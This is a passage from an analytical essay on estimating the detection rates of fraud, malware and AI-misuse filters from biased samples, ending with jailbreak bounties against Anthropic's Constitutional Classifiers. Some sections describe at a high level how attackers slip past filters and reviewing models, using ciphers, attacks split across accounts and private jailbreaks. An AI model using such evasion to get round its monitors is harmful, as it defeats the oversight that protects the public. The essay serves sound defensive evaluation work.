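2. Something affects detection without affecting fraud, such as which examiner happens to receive the return.
3. The researchers know the mathematical form of the two equations, or know that some examiners find everything.
4. Any unmeasured influences on fraud and on detection are unrelated, or related in a way that the model allows for.

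The fourth is doubtful when the most determined cheats are also the best at hiding. The third affects the size of the estimate most, because the data contain little information about fraud that no examiner finds.

The IRS uses a version of this method. It estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found and raises the other examiners' results to that level. According to GAO, this nearly doubled the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016, from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Almost half of the official estimate for individuals is therefore tax that no auditor found. For one-person businesses, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

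IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the adjustment was too large or too small. It would be too small if all examiners missed the same things, and too large if some reported violations that weren't there. The IRS can't easily check because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, however, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners separately screened returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two teams generally picked out different possible problems. If the usual examiners never notice the problems that the specialists pick out, comparing them with the best of their own group won't reveal what they all miss.

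In *Detection of Automobile Insurance Fraud With Discrete Choice Models and Misclassified Claims* (2002), Artís, Ayuso and Guillén analysed Spanish car-insurance claims in which fraud was over-represented. They corrected for the sampling and allowed for the possibility that some claims labelled honest were fraudulent. An insurer needs both corrections, because if it gives each unsuspicious claim a weight of 50, overlooking one fraud among them removes 50 frauds from the estimate.

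### Letting some blocked payments through

A payment company that blocks a card payment never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. It usually finds out about fraud when the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back, and nobody disputes a blocked payment. The company can therefore count the frauds its filter missed, if cardholders notice them, but not the frauds it stopped.

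Michael Manapat, then at the payment company Stripe, described a solution in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. The company lets through a small random share of the payments that its filter would otherwise block, waits for disputes, and weights each of these payments by 1/p, where p is the probability of letting it through.

Suppose a filter would block 10,000 of a million payments. The company releases 200 (2%) of those at random, and 120 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 50 that the filter would block, so about 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and about 4,000 were legitimate. If cardholders dispute another 2,000 payments that the filter had approved, the detection rate is about 6,000 out of 8,000, or 75%. If the company had assumed that every blocked payment was fraudulent, it would have reported 83%.

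The 120 released frauds cost $6,000, at an average of $50 each. The company can reduce the cost by releasing borderline payments more often than those that look almost certainly fraudulent. As long as every payment has some chance of release, the weights correct for the unequal release rates.

The released payments are also useful for training. If the old filter blocks every case of some kind of fraud, the training data for a new filter built only on completed payments will contain no examples of it. The company might switch to the new filter because it scores better on recent data, and then find that the old fraud comes back.

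### Reviewing random conversations with an AI model

An AI developer has the opposite gap in its knowledge. It can read the requests its filter blocked, but it seldom hears about those the filter missed, because a victim of a phishing email doesn't know which model wrote it. A developer therefore learns most from randomly reviewing conversations that nothing flagged.

Letting a random share of blocked requests through would be acceptable for some kinds of misuse. If a filter wrongly blocks many people who want help with a crude joke, releasing one in a hundred does little harm. Releasing one in a hundred requests for help with a biological weapon would be indefensible, since the harm from a single success could outweigh everything learned from the test. The developer can instead have the model write an answer in a closed system, without sending it, and have a reviewer judge whether it would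 have helped. A payment company can't do this, because it needs the cardholder's reaction. The closed test still leaves out what the user would have done next, such as asking again in different words, and the stored answers would need careful protection.

Some developers already study samples of their own traffic. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. An AI model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that employees can look for patterns without reading people's chats. Anthropic compared the groups that Clio rated as concerning with the output of its existing safety classifiers. The classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and flagged harmless conversations, including some about the game Dungeons & Dragons.

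In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to screen about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. OpenAI similarly estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, but warned that small differences in measurement could change such low figures considerably.

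Both estimates concern users at risk, who mostly have no reason to disguise what they write, whereas people who misuse a model often do. Like tax examiners, reviewers measure only F × D. An expert in online fraud may not recognise a dangerous question about virology, and a request for one harmless-looking piece of code may be part of an attack spread over 20 accounts. Developers can reduce the second problem by sampling whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, instead of single conversations. But the kind of software Hou and colleagues studied, which relays many people's requests through shared accounts, would mix an attacker's conversations with everybody else's.

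Developers can give the same conversation to several reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts, which is an advantage over the IRS. The overlap in their findings also makes recapture estimates possible. Neither method helps with misuse that all the reviewers would mistake for ordinary work.

Some conversations have no chance of selection, so their p is zero. A developer that has promised a business customer not to keep its data can't review that customer's conversations later, and no developer sees what people do with a model they have downloaded. A developer can report what share of its traffic these conversations make up, as DWP does for benefits it didn't measure.

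### What rarity costs

DWP can learn a lot from 4,000 Universal Credit claims because it pays the wrong amount on almost a quarter of them. Serious misuse of AI models is much rarer. If a share q of conversations involve misuse, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

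(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no misuse, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 300 cases of misuse a day, or 600 if the reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they read.

A random audit can leave a filter's detection rate very uncertain. Suppose a filter on this service catches 50 cases of misuse a day, and reviewers who never make mistakes find none in 10,000 random conversations that it let through. The filter may have caught all the misuse, or it may have missed 300 cases a day and caught only 14%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 540,000 conversations without finding a case. At 10,000 a day, this would take 54 days, during which attackers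 might change their methods.

Random review works much better for common kinds of misuse. If 0.5% of conversations involve spam, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. That is precise enough to see whether a new filter has halved the rate.

Checking suspicious conversations more often, as the insurer did with claims, helps only if the misuse looks suspicious. Suppose an AI model ranks the million conversations, and people read 2,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious and 8,000 of the other 990,000. They will learn much more about the first group. But if they find nothing in the second, it could still contain about 370 cases a day, more than the 300 that could remain if they had found nothing in a plain random sample of the same total size.

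AI models can read far more conversations than people can. If a model reviewed 540,000 and raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, people would have to check only about 540 false alarms. But the reviewing model may have the same weaknesses as the filter, especially if the developer built both from the same base model. A cipher that hides a request from the filter may also hide it from the reviewing model. D is then close to zero for the attacks that got through, and reading ten times as many conversations won't help.

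Developers can estimate how many attacks the reviewer misses by hiding known attacks among the conversations and counting how many it finds. If it finds 80 of 100, they can divide the measured rate of misuse by 0.8. This correction is right only if real attacks are as easy to recognise as the planted ones, and developers can plant only attacks that they have obtained or invented.

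## Time order, several sources and recapture in malware research

Researchers who test malware detectors can use only malware that somebody has found, so they have the same difficulty as a developer who plants known attacks, but they have many more samples. AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of Android apps from many app stores, along with the verdicts of dozens of antivirus products. Researchers can draw samples from it in different ways, run the same detector on each, and see how much its score depends on the sample.

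### Detectors that recognised the app store

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third settled disputes. Sampling bias was the most common of the ten pitfalls they looked for, present in 60% of the papers and at least partly present in 90%. The papers were chosen as typical examples, not at random, so the 60% is not an estimate for the whole field. Still, of the 49 reviewed-paper authors who answered a survey, 69% thought sampling bias was frequent in security papers.

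About 80% of the Android apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app stores. Random sampling therefore produces a biased dataset, with most harmless apps coming from Google Play and most malicious ones from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other, then trained and tested two detectors on each.

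| Detector | Malware caught, Chinese stores | Malware caught, Google Play | Accuracy, Chinese stores | Accuracy, Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 96.4% | 84.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS | 88.3% | 73.4% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. Detection of malware dropped, but accuracy hardly changed because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one. Some of the drop may have occurred because malware on Google Play has already passed Google's checks and is harder to detect.

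Testers could easily make the same mistake with a misuse filter. If the harmful prompts in a test set come from a jailbreak website and the harmless ones from customers' chats, a filter can score well by recognising templates that are common on the website. To prevent this, testers need harmless prompts that use the same templates, such as an innocent question inside the same role-play or cipher. Jabarian and Imas did something similar for AI-content detectors when they had AI models write a counterpart to each human passage, which kept the genre the same for human and AI text.

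### Counting families instead of files

A large malware collection can contain little variety. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) examined 44,958 files that people had submitted to a public malware-analysis service in January 2011. According to one antivirus company's labels, almost 80% of the files belonged to 10% of the malware families (groups of closely related programs). A detector could therefore have caught almost 80% of the files while missing 90% of the families.

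Rossow and colleagues also estimated that between 3% and 33% of the files were legitimate software. When they ran 10,670 of the files, only 39.7% produced any network traffic, and some of those tried to reach servers that no longer worked or that security organisations had taken over.

Their guidelines for malware experiments cover safety and the technical set-up as well as sampling. On sampling, they ask researchers to:

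- remove legitimate software and malware that no longer works;
- balance the sample so that a few families don't dominate it;
- keep whole families out of the training data if they want to claim that a detector catches new kinds of malware;
- name the families, and say when they ran each file and how they chose it;
- explain what the detector missed, and check that what it caught was varied;
- test the detector on computers in everyday use by other people.

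Rossow and colleagues then checked 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 against the full list. The median paper used eight malware families, and five papers used only one. None of the 16 papers that should have removed dead malware mentioned doing so, and none of the eight that should have separated training and test families discussed it.

A sample balanced by family measures the share of methods that a detector catches, not the share of attempts. An unbalanced sample doesn't measure the share of attempts either, because some malware rewrites itself for each new victim and fills collections with its variants. To estimate that share, testers need separate evidence of how often attackers use each family.

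Compilers of a jailbreak test set should therefore label each prompt with the method behind it and report the number of methods as well as the number of prompts. Likewise, in a test of AI-content detectors, a thousand essays from one humanizer are more like one malware family than a thousand separate attacks.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

The dates of the files matter too. Many researchers mix files from several years and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. The detector then learns from some files that are newer than the ones it has to judge, and it has usually seen close relatives of everything in the test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for avoiding this and two related errors:

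1. Every file in the training set must be older than every file in the test set.
2. The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in actual use. For Android, they found estimates between 6% and 18.8% and settled on 10%.

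They tried out the rules on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. To compare detectors they used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged apps that are really malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The columns give the share of malware in both the training set and the test set.

| | DREBIN, 90% malware | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware |
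|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Both detectors seem to perform well on future samples with 90% malware. With a realistic share of malware, DREBIN's score falls by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half, so a researcher who broke only the third rule would have missed most of the decline.

The share of malware in a test set affects precision but not recall. A detector that catches 90% of malicious items and flags 5% of harmless ones has a recall of 90% whatever that share is, but its precision varies. If 90% of all items are malicious, 99% of its alarms are correct. If 10% are malicious, two-thirds are correct. If one item in a thousand is malicious, which would be a lot of misuse for an AI service, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

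The rules also changed the ranking of the three detectors in the study. MaMaDroid had the best published score but came last over the 24 test months, averaging 0.32, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even regularly retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

To apply the rules to jailbreaks, a developer would have to record when each one first appeared, finish training the filter before the earliest of those dates, and report results month by month. Training of the model behind the filter would also have to end before that date, because its training data may include descriptions of public jailbreaks. A test of an AI-content detector would need generators and humanizers released after the detector.

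Even then, the dates show only when attacks became public, so the test doesn't measure how well a defence works against attacks that are still private.

### Two careful datasets that disagree

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, showed that researchers can follow all three rules and still get conflicting results. They compared two datasets used in earlier research at leading conferences, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. For each pair of consecutive years, they trained five detectors on the first year and tested them on the second. DREBIN's average score was 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent. HCC, the best of the five, averaged 0.90 and 0.71. Every detector did better on APIGraph, by 0.16 to 0.21.

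Chow and colleagues name five sources of bias that the rules don't remove:

| Source of bias | What they found | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of date | Scores looked stable in 2017 when they sorted apps by the date of creation, but fell when they used the approximate date of publication | Use the date of publication |
| Lucky years | On Transcendent, one detector scored 0.52 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, but 0.82 a year later | Average over several pairs of years and report the spread |
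| App stores | DREBIN trained on Google Play apps scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores | Take harmless and malicious apps from the same store, and test on each store separately |
| Threshold for malware | Requiring 15 antivirus products to flag an app, instead of 4, cut the usable share of AndroZoo's malware from 44% to 14% and favoured certain stores | Require only 4 |
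| Size | A statistically sound monthly sample needed about 650 malicious apps a month, while the two datasets averaged 373 and 439 | Calculate the size needed for each month |

The most extreme result came from swapping app stores. Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other stores. It scored 0.90 on a test set with the same arrangement, but 0.08 when they swapped the stores so that the malware came from Google Play. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment by Arp and colleagues, because a detector that recognised malicious behaviour could hardly have scored so low. The difference in sources may also explain much of APIGraph's higher scores, since nearly all of its harmless apps are from Google Play and 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, a malware archive.

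Chow and colleagues then followed their own advice and collected 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The best detector averaged 0.59. They kept the malware share at 10% because they had no better figure, although they suspect this estimate is out of date.

None of these precautions helps with malware that antivirus products miss. Pendlebury and colleagues treated an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo. Malware that every product misses is therefore labeled harmless in the test set, and if a new detector catches it, the detection is counted as a false alarm. Chow and colleagues regard the apps left out as an unsolved problem, and Arp and colleagues warn that removing uncertain cases from test data is itself a form of sampling bias.

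The developer of a misuse filter would repeat this error by discarding every prompt on which graders disagree, because those prompts may well be the hardest for the filter to classify. Two of the other precautions also apply to jailbreak testing. Testers should cover several periods, in case one happened to be easy, and report results separately for each source of jailbreaks.

### Correcting a sample with unlabelled data

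Experts need time to decide whether a file is malicious, but unlabelled files are easy to collect. In *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data*, Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues (2024) first use unlabelled files to check for bias. They pool the training set with unlabelled files from the field and train a simple classifier to tell which set each file came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are practically indistinguishable. If it is right at least 60% of the time, they conclude that the training set is biased.

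Their more successful method for correcting the bias works as follows:

1. Train a detector on the labelled files and let it guess the labels of the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a second detector on the unlabelled files, using those guesses.
3. Have the second detector label the original files. Their true labels are known, so its mistakes give an idea of how good the guesses were.
4. Adjust the part that the two detectors share in order to reduce those mistakes, and repeat.
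5. Add the unlabelled files with the most confident guesses to the training set, and train the final detector on everything.

A detector trained on a sample from AndroZoo had an F1 score of 0.83 on the Transcendent data, which rose to 0.937 after the correction. A detector trained on labelled Transcendent data scored 0.96, so the correction closed about four-fifths of the gap without using any Transcendent labels.

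For the correction to work, the unlabelled files must be closer to what the detector will scan in use than the training set is. All the data must also come from about the same period, and similar files must usually deserve the same label. When the researchers included test files unlike anything in either set, the correction recovered only 12.4 of a possible 22.7 points. The experiments also used existing research datasets with the labels hidden as field data, and these are probably tidier than a company's actual traffic.

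Thirumuruganathan and colleagues' method improves the detector but does not measure its performance. They could calculate its score of 0.937 only because they had the true labels of the test files. They say that a company would need an expert to label hundreds of items from the field to estimate the detector's score there.

AI developers have plenty of unlabelled conversations, but very few involve misuse, whereas about 10% of the Android apps in these experiments were malicious. If a developer compared a test set with all of a service's traffic, they would mostly be comparing harmless conversations with each other. Comparing only suspicious conversations would leave out the jailbreaks that look innocent.

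The assumption about similar items is a bigger problem. An adaptive attacker tries to make a malicious request resemble ordinary ones, and a humanizer tries to make AI text resemble human writing. The first detector would then confidently label these items harmless, and the correction would train the final detector to let them through. The method is better suited to a sample skewed because the people who compiled it took shortcuts than to one skewed because attackers are hiding.

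### How little the lists overlap

A company can also look for what its sample lacks by comparing it with somebody else's. Musat and Petre (2010), who worked for the antivirus company BitDefender, wrote in *On the relevance of spam feeds* that most vendors with a satisfactory detection rate come to believe their own feed (their regular supply of spam) represents all the spam in circulation. This belief does little harm until a vendor has to reduce the spam it misses to a tenth to stay competitive and needs samples of the rarer kinds.

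Pitsillidis, Kanich and colleagues (2012), in *Taster's choice*, compared spam feeds directly. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, did the same for commercial threat intelligence, which consists largely of lists of internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that attackers have used. They compared two leading vendors and found 13.0% of the first vendor's entries on the second's list, and 1.3% of the second's on the first's. The vendors' lists had almost no overlap with four large free lists.

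For 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%, so a difference in which attackers they followed doesn't fully explain the low overlap. When an entry did appear on both lists, one vendor was on average a month behind the other. The overlap may be low partly because attackers change their addresses often and use different ones for different victims. A high price evidently doesn't guarantee that a feed has wide coverage. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) also found significant limitations when it examined a broad range of public and commercial lists.

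A new source adds most when it covers what the others miss. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a volunteer community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's whole blocklist, but only 25.1% of the COVID-19-related ones.

This is a reason to build a jailbreak test set from sources that obtain attacks in different ways, such as bounties, merchants and a company's own logs. Three websites that repost each other's prompts are closer to one source than to three. Testers of AI-content detectors could similarly combine text from paid humanizers, free humanizers and investigations of actual fraud.

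### Estimating what is on neither list

Researchers can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many attacks are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch then indicates what share of all the fish they caught the first time.

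Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of attacks on each list, and m the number on both. Then:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 200 attacks, the other has 150, and they share 60, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. The second list contains 60 of the first list's 200 attacks, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all attacks, its 150 attacks are 30% of 500. The two lists contain 290 different attacks, so an estimated 210 are on neither. The 95% margin of error is about 80 either way.

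Now suppose another 300 attacks exist whose owners never sell, post or submit them, so they can't appear on either list. The true total is 800, but the lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 500. The margin of error runs only from about 420 to 580, so it doesn't include the true total.

The mistake also affects the bounds on the detection rate. If a filter catches 95% of the 290 listed attacks, the worst-case bounds on its detection rate for all attacks are 55% and 97% when the total is 500, and 34% and 98% when the total is 800.

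Lists drawn from the same markets lower the estimate further. If the two compilers buy from the same merchants and so share 100 attacks instead of 60, the formula gives a total of 300. That is only 50 more than the 250 different attacks on their lists, so the compilers would think they had nearly everything.

The estimate can also be too low when compilers work separately, because some attacks are easier to find than others. Say there are 100 famous attacks and 400 obscure ones, and each compiler independently finds 80% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list will have about 120 attacks, with 68 on both, and the estimate will be 212 instead of 500. Estimating each group separately gives the right answers, 100 and 400. But the testers must know which attacks are obscure, and the estimate of 400 depends on just four shared attacks.

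The estimate can also be too high if two compilers specialise in different kinds of attack, because their lists will overlap too little. This makes the threat-intelligence figures hard to interpret. If the two vendors' lists were independent, the first would cover about 1.3% of all entries and the second about 13%, or about 14% together. Real coverage could be higher if the vendors watch different regions or customers, and lower if many attacks reach neither of them. *Commercial threat intelligence*, the study's summary, concludes only that vendors' coverage seems very limited.

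Statisticians with three or more lists can estimate some of the dependence between them, but adding lists doesn't account for attacks that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

To use the method on jailbreaks, testers need separately compiled lists from the same period for the same model. They also have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same. Matching exact wording treats trivial variations as different attacks and makes the total far too high, while matching only broad techniques puts almost everything on both lists. With a sensible matching rule, the estimate is best read as a minimum, because private attacks and shared sources both make it too low. Humanizers are easier to match by name, although two brands may sell the same program.

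### Attacks that come to a decoy

A honeypot can provide a list that doesn't depend on merchants or volunteers. It also records failed attempts and the order and timing of an attacker's steps, none of which comes with a purchased jailbreak. Honeypots supplied some of the malware that Rossow and colleagues studied.

The weakness of honeypots is that they mostly attract attackers who try many targets. If an attacker contacts a random share f of all servers, and h of the servers are decoys, then approximately:

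Chance of reaching a decoy = 1 − (1 − f)ʰ

With four decoys, the number in the Ollama study, a program that scans every server is certain to be recorded. An attacker who tries a tenth of all servers has a 34% chance of being recorded, and one who tries one in 10,000 has a 0.04% chance. Researchers would need about 6,900 decoys for an even chance of recording that last attacker. If they knew what fraction of servers each attacker tries, inverse-probability weighting could correct for these unequal chances. It could not correct for the absence of targeted attackers, who never reach a decoy.

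Attackers may also notice that researchers are running their malware. Rossow and colleagues saw some spam programs stop working when safety measures redirected the programs' emails to a local server that accepted everything. In more than a third of the active malware families, at least one program sent out details such as the computer's network address or user name, which could help the attacker recognise a researcher's machine.

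A decoy for collecting jailbreaks would need to run a real model, because an attacker who gets scripted replies has no reason to try anything elaborate. It would also have to avoid giving real help with a crime, but most visitors will leave if it refuses everything, and experts may notice if it gives false answers.

The choice of model also affects which jailbreaks a decoy collects. Nobody needs a valuable private jailbreak for a poorly protected model on an exposed server, so a decoy running one would collect mainly weak jailbreaks, even from skilled attackers. A well-protected decoy might attract stronger ones, but its operators would have to give strangers a reason to use it instead of the developer's own service.

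For AI-content detectors, researchers could set up phone numbers and email accounts for fictitious people and collect the cloned voices and AI-written messages that arrive. These samples would mostly come from mass campaigns, and the researchers would often have no independent proof that a machine had made them.

Researchers who want to record targeted attacks have to give somebody a reason to attack the decoy. The hack-for-hire study did this by paying for attacks on invented victims, but it could record only attackers willing to work for a stranger.

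## Grouping attacks by the effort they cost

A tester who can't buy or attract expensive attacks can pay people to make them. The tester defines strata in advance by how much time, money and skill the attackers may use, hires several teams for each stratum, and reports a separate detection rate for each. Owners of private attacks don't have to give them up, because the tester is buying labour instead of finished attacks. But two laboratories that examine the same attack must roughly agree on how much effort it took, a problem that the people who certify bank card chips have worked on for years.

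### Points for time, skill and equipment

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Laboratories attack a product and score each successful attack by its "attack potential", the effort an attacker would need. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide for European laboratories, has two sets of points. One is for finding the attack and showing that it works. The other is for repeating it on another card, on the assumption that a different attacker does this with written instructions. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists the range for each factor:

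| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 9 (most closely guarded) | 0 to 5 |
| Access | 0 (fewer than 10 cards) to 3 (100 or more) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 1 (standard, under €10,000) to 7 (several custom-built machines) | 2 to 8 |

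The laboratory can add up to 9 points if the attackers needed special samples whose secrets they already knew. It then totals the points for the easiest attack that worked. A product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating. A total of 16–20 means that the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21–24 "enhanced-basic", 25–30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high".

Suppose an expert needs three weeks to find an attack, using public information, one card and standard equipment. Finding the attack scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, a total of 9. A moderately skilled person can then repeat it in an afternoon, which adds 3 points for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total is 16, just enough for a basic rating. If somebody improves the instructions so that a layman can repeat the attack in under an hour, the score for repeating it drops from 7 to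 2, the total falls to 11, and the product loses its rating.

Jailbreaks need the same two scores. An expert might spend 500 hours finding a jailbreak that a beginner can paste in a minute. The effort needed to find it indicates how many people could be the first to use it, and the effort needed to repeat it indicates how many could use it once it spreads. The Joint Interpretation Library calls full sharing a worst case, since rival criminal organisations may not share an attack they profit from. While the owner keeps the jailbreak private, everyone else still has to find it themselves.

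A certificate records how much effort the easiest known attack takes, not a detection rate. This suits a buyer who expects a determined attacker to look for the weakest point. The measure also has an upper limit. According to the guide, evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. They can award the points for more than four months only by extrapolating from well-understood measurements, not from intuition or a lucky success. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) adds that evaluators need not test weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the one assumed could exploit.

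The point values also depend on the product. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, argues that laboratories apply the smartcard scores to products the scores were never meant for. Smartcards face mostly physical attacks, while connected devices face remote ones that can spread to millions of users. He also points out that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts. In his example, an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor combined four flaws, each worth only 6 to 8 points for the finding phase. Scoring them one by one would underestimate the work of combining them. AI developers would therefore need their own scale, with factors such as the number of accounts an attacker uses and whether the attacker can see the filter's decisions.

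### Fakes on a budget

Laboratories that test face and fingerprint systems report a success rate at each level of effort. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers methods for testing whether a system detects fakes shown to its sensor, such as a photograph or a mask. As VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains, the familiar Levels 1 to 3 come from iBeta, an American test laboratory, not from the standard. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, has its own Levels A to C.

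iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) gives the limits on materials and the pass marks for the first two levels. The time limits come from iBeta's letters about one Level 1 test (Borgstrom, 2026), one Level 2 test (iBeta, 2026) and one Level 3 test (Borgstrom, 2026). The FIDO Alliance's rules are in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

| Level | Typical fakes of a face | Time per type of fake | Budget or skill | Types × tries | Successes allowed |
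|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta 1 | Photos, paper masks, short videos | 8 hours | $30 of materials | 6 × 150 | None |
| iBeta 2 | Silicone, latex or resin masks | 24 hours | $300 of materials | 5 × 150 | 1% |
| iBeta 3 | Custom-made realistic masks | 56 hours | Thousands of dollars | 3 × 150 | 5% of each type |
| FIDO A | Printed or displayed photos | Up to a day | Layman | 6 × 150 | 7% or 15% of each type |
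| FIDO B | Paper masks, videos of the person | Up to a week | Moderately skilled | 8 × 150 | 7% or 15% of each type |
| FIDO C | Silicone or theatrical masks | Over a week | Experts | Not tested | |

The limit for each attack type is 7% or 15%, depending on which FIDO certificate the company wants. For checking people's identity remotely, FIDO also requires that fewer than 4% of all 2,100 tries succeed. The limit for each type matters because a low average can include a type that always works. If two of 14 types succeeded on every try and the rest always failed, the average would be 14.3%, still within a 15% limit.

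FIDO's procedure requires laboratories to check that each fake works, for instance by trying it on a similar system that doesn't detect fakes. This removes duds without using the defence under test. Four of the eight Level B types must also be tailored to the product, so the test includes some attacks designed for the defence.

Borgstrom, iBeta's director of biometrics, reported that none of 900 tries beat Verigram's product in the Level 1 test, and none of 450 beat Yoti's in the Level 3 test. If tries were independent, the rule of three would put the error rate of Yoti's product below 0.7%. But the 450 tries used only three types of fake. Suppose each type of expensive mask either beats the product regularly or never does. Even if 63% of such types could beat it, three chosen at random would all fail about one time in 20. For an attacker choosing among masks, the sample size is closer to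 three than to 450, just as thousands of malware files can come from a few families.

Retries also make a pass less informative. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, says that a company may retry once after failing during the main test. A product that accepts one fake in a thousand has a 41% chance of stopping all 900 fakes at Level 1. With one retry, its chance of passing rises to 65%, even if the product hasn't improved.

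A buyer also needs to know how often each product rejected real people, which iBeta gives only in the full reports. FIDO sets a limit on such rejections.

Other conditions make these tests harder on the product than real life would be. The people whose faces iBeta copied cooperated fully and supplied high-quality images, which a criminal might struggle to get. But FIDO's hands-on test leaves out injection attacks, in which someone feeds a fake video straight into the software instead of showing it to the camera. For remote identity checks, FIDO requires only that the company document its protections against these attacks and that the laboratory review the document. A product could therefore stop a mask costing thousands of dollars and still accept a cheap deepfake that bypasses the camera. Testing more expensive masks wouldn't reveal this weakness, because attacks differ in more than effort.

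### What a prize buys

If nobody claims a bounty, either the attack is hard to make or the people who could make it didn't want the money. To tell the difference, a tester needs to know at least how many people tried and for how long.

Anthropic published unusually complete figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two tests below. The company then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. In the bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The demonstration's eight questions were about chemical weapons.

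| Test | Attackers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype | 183 active participants, for up to $15,000 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test of an improved version | AI-generated jailbreak prompts | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without the filters |
| Public demonstration | 339 participants, who won $55,000 in all | About 3,700 hours | Four people answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

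The automated test showed that the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that had worked without them, but it did not measure whether a universal jailbreak would take ten hours or ten thousand. The bounty result alone might suggest that no such jailbreak was within reach, but the demonstration a few weeks later produced one. The prototype in the bounty refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so part of the difference between the bounty and demonstration results may come from changes to the filters.

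The two human tests are compatible even without such changes. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak means, at 95% confidence, that they turn up less than once per 1,000 hours. A rate of one in 3,700 hours fits that limit. But some hours are more likely to produce a jailbreak than others. The bounty's participants averaged about 16 hours each, and an attack that takes one person 200 hours of uninterrupted work might never appear, however many people spend a weekend on it.

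The demonstration paid its winners a total of about $15 for each hour spent by all participants, far below what a security consultant charges, so many people presumably took part out of interest or for the recognition. Such a contest can collect a large and varied sample cheaply, but it is not a good way to get a month of work from somebody with other offers.

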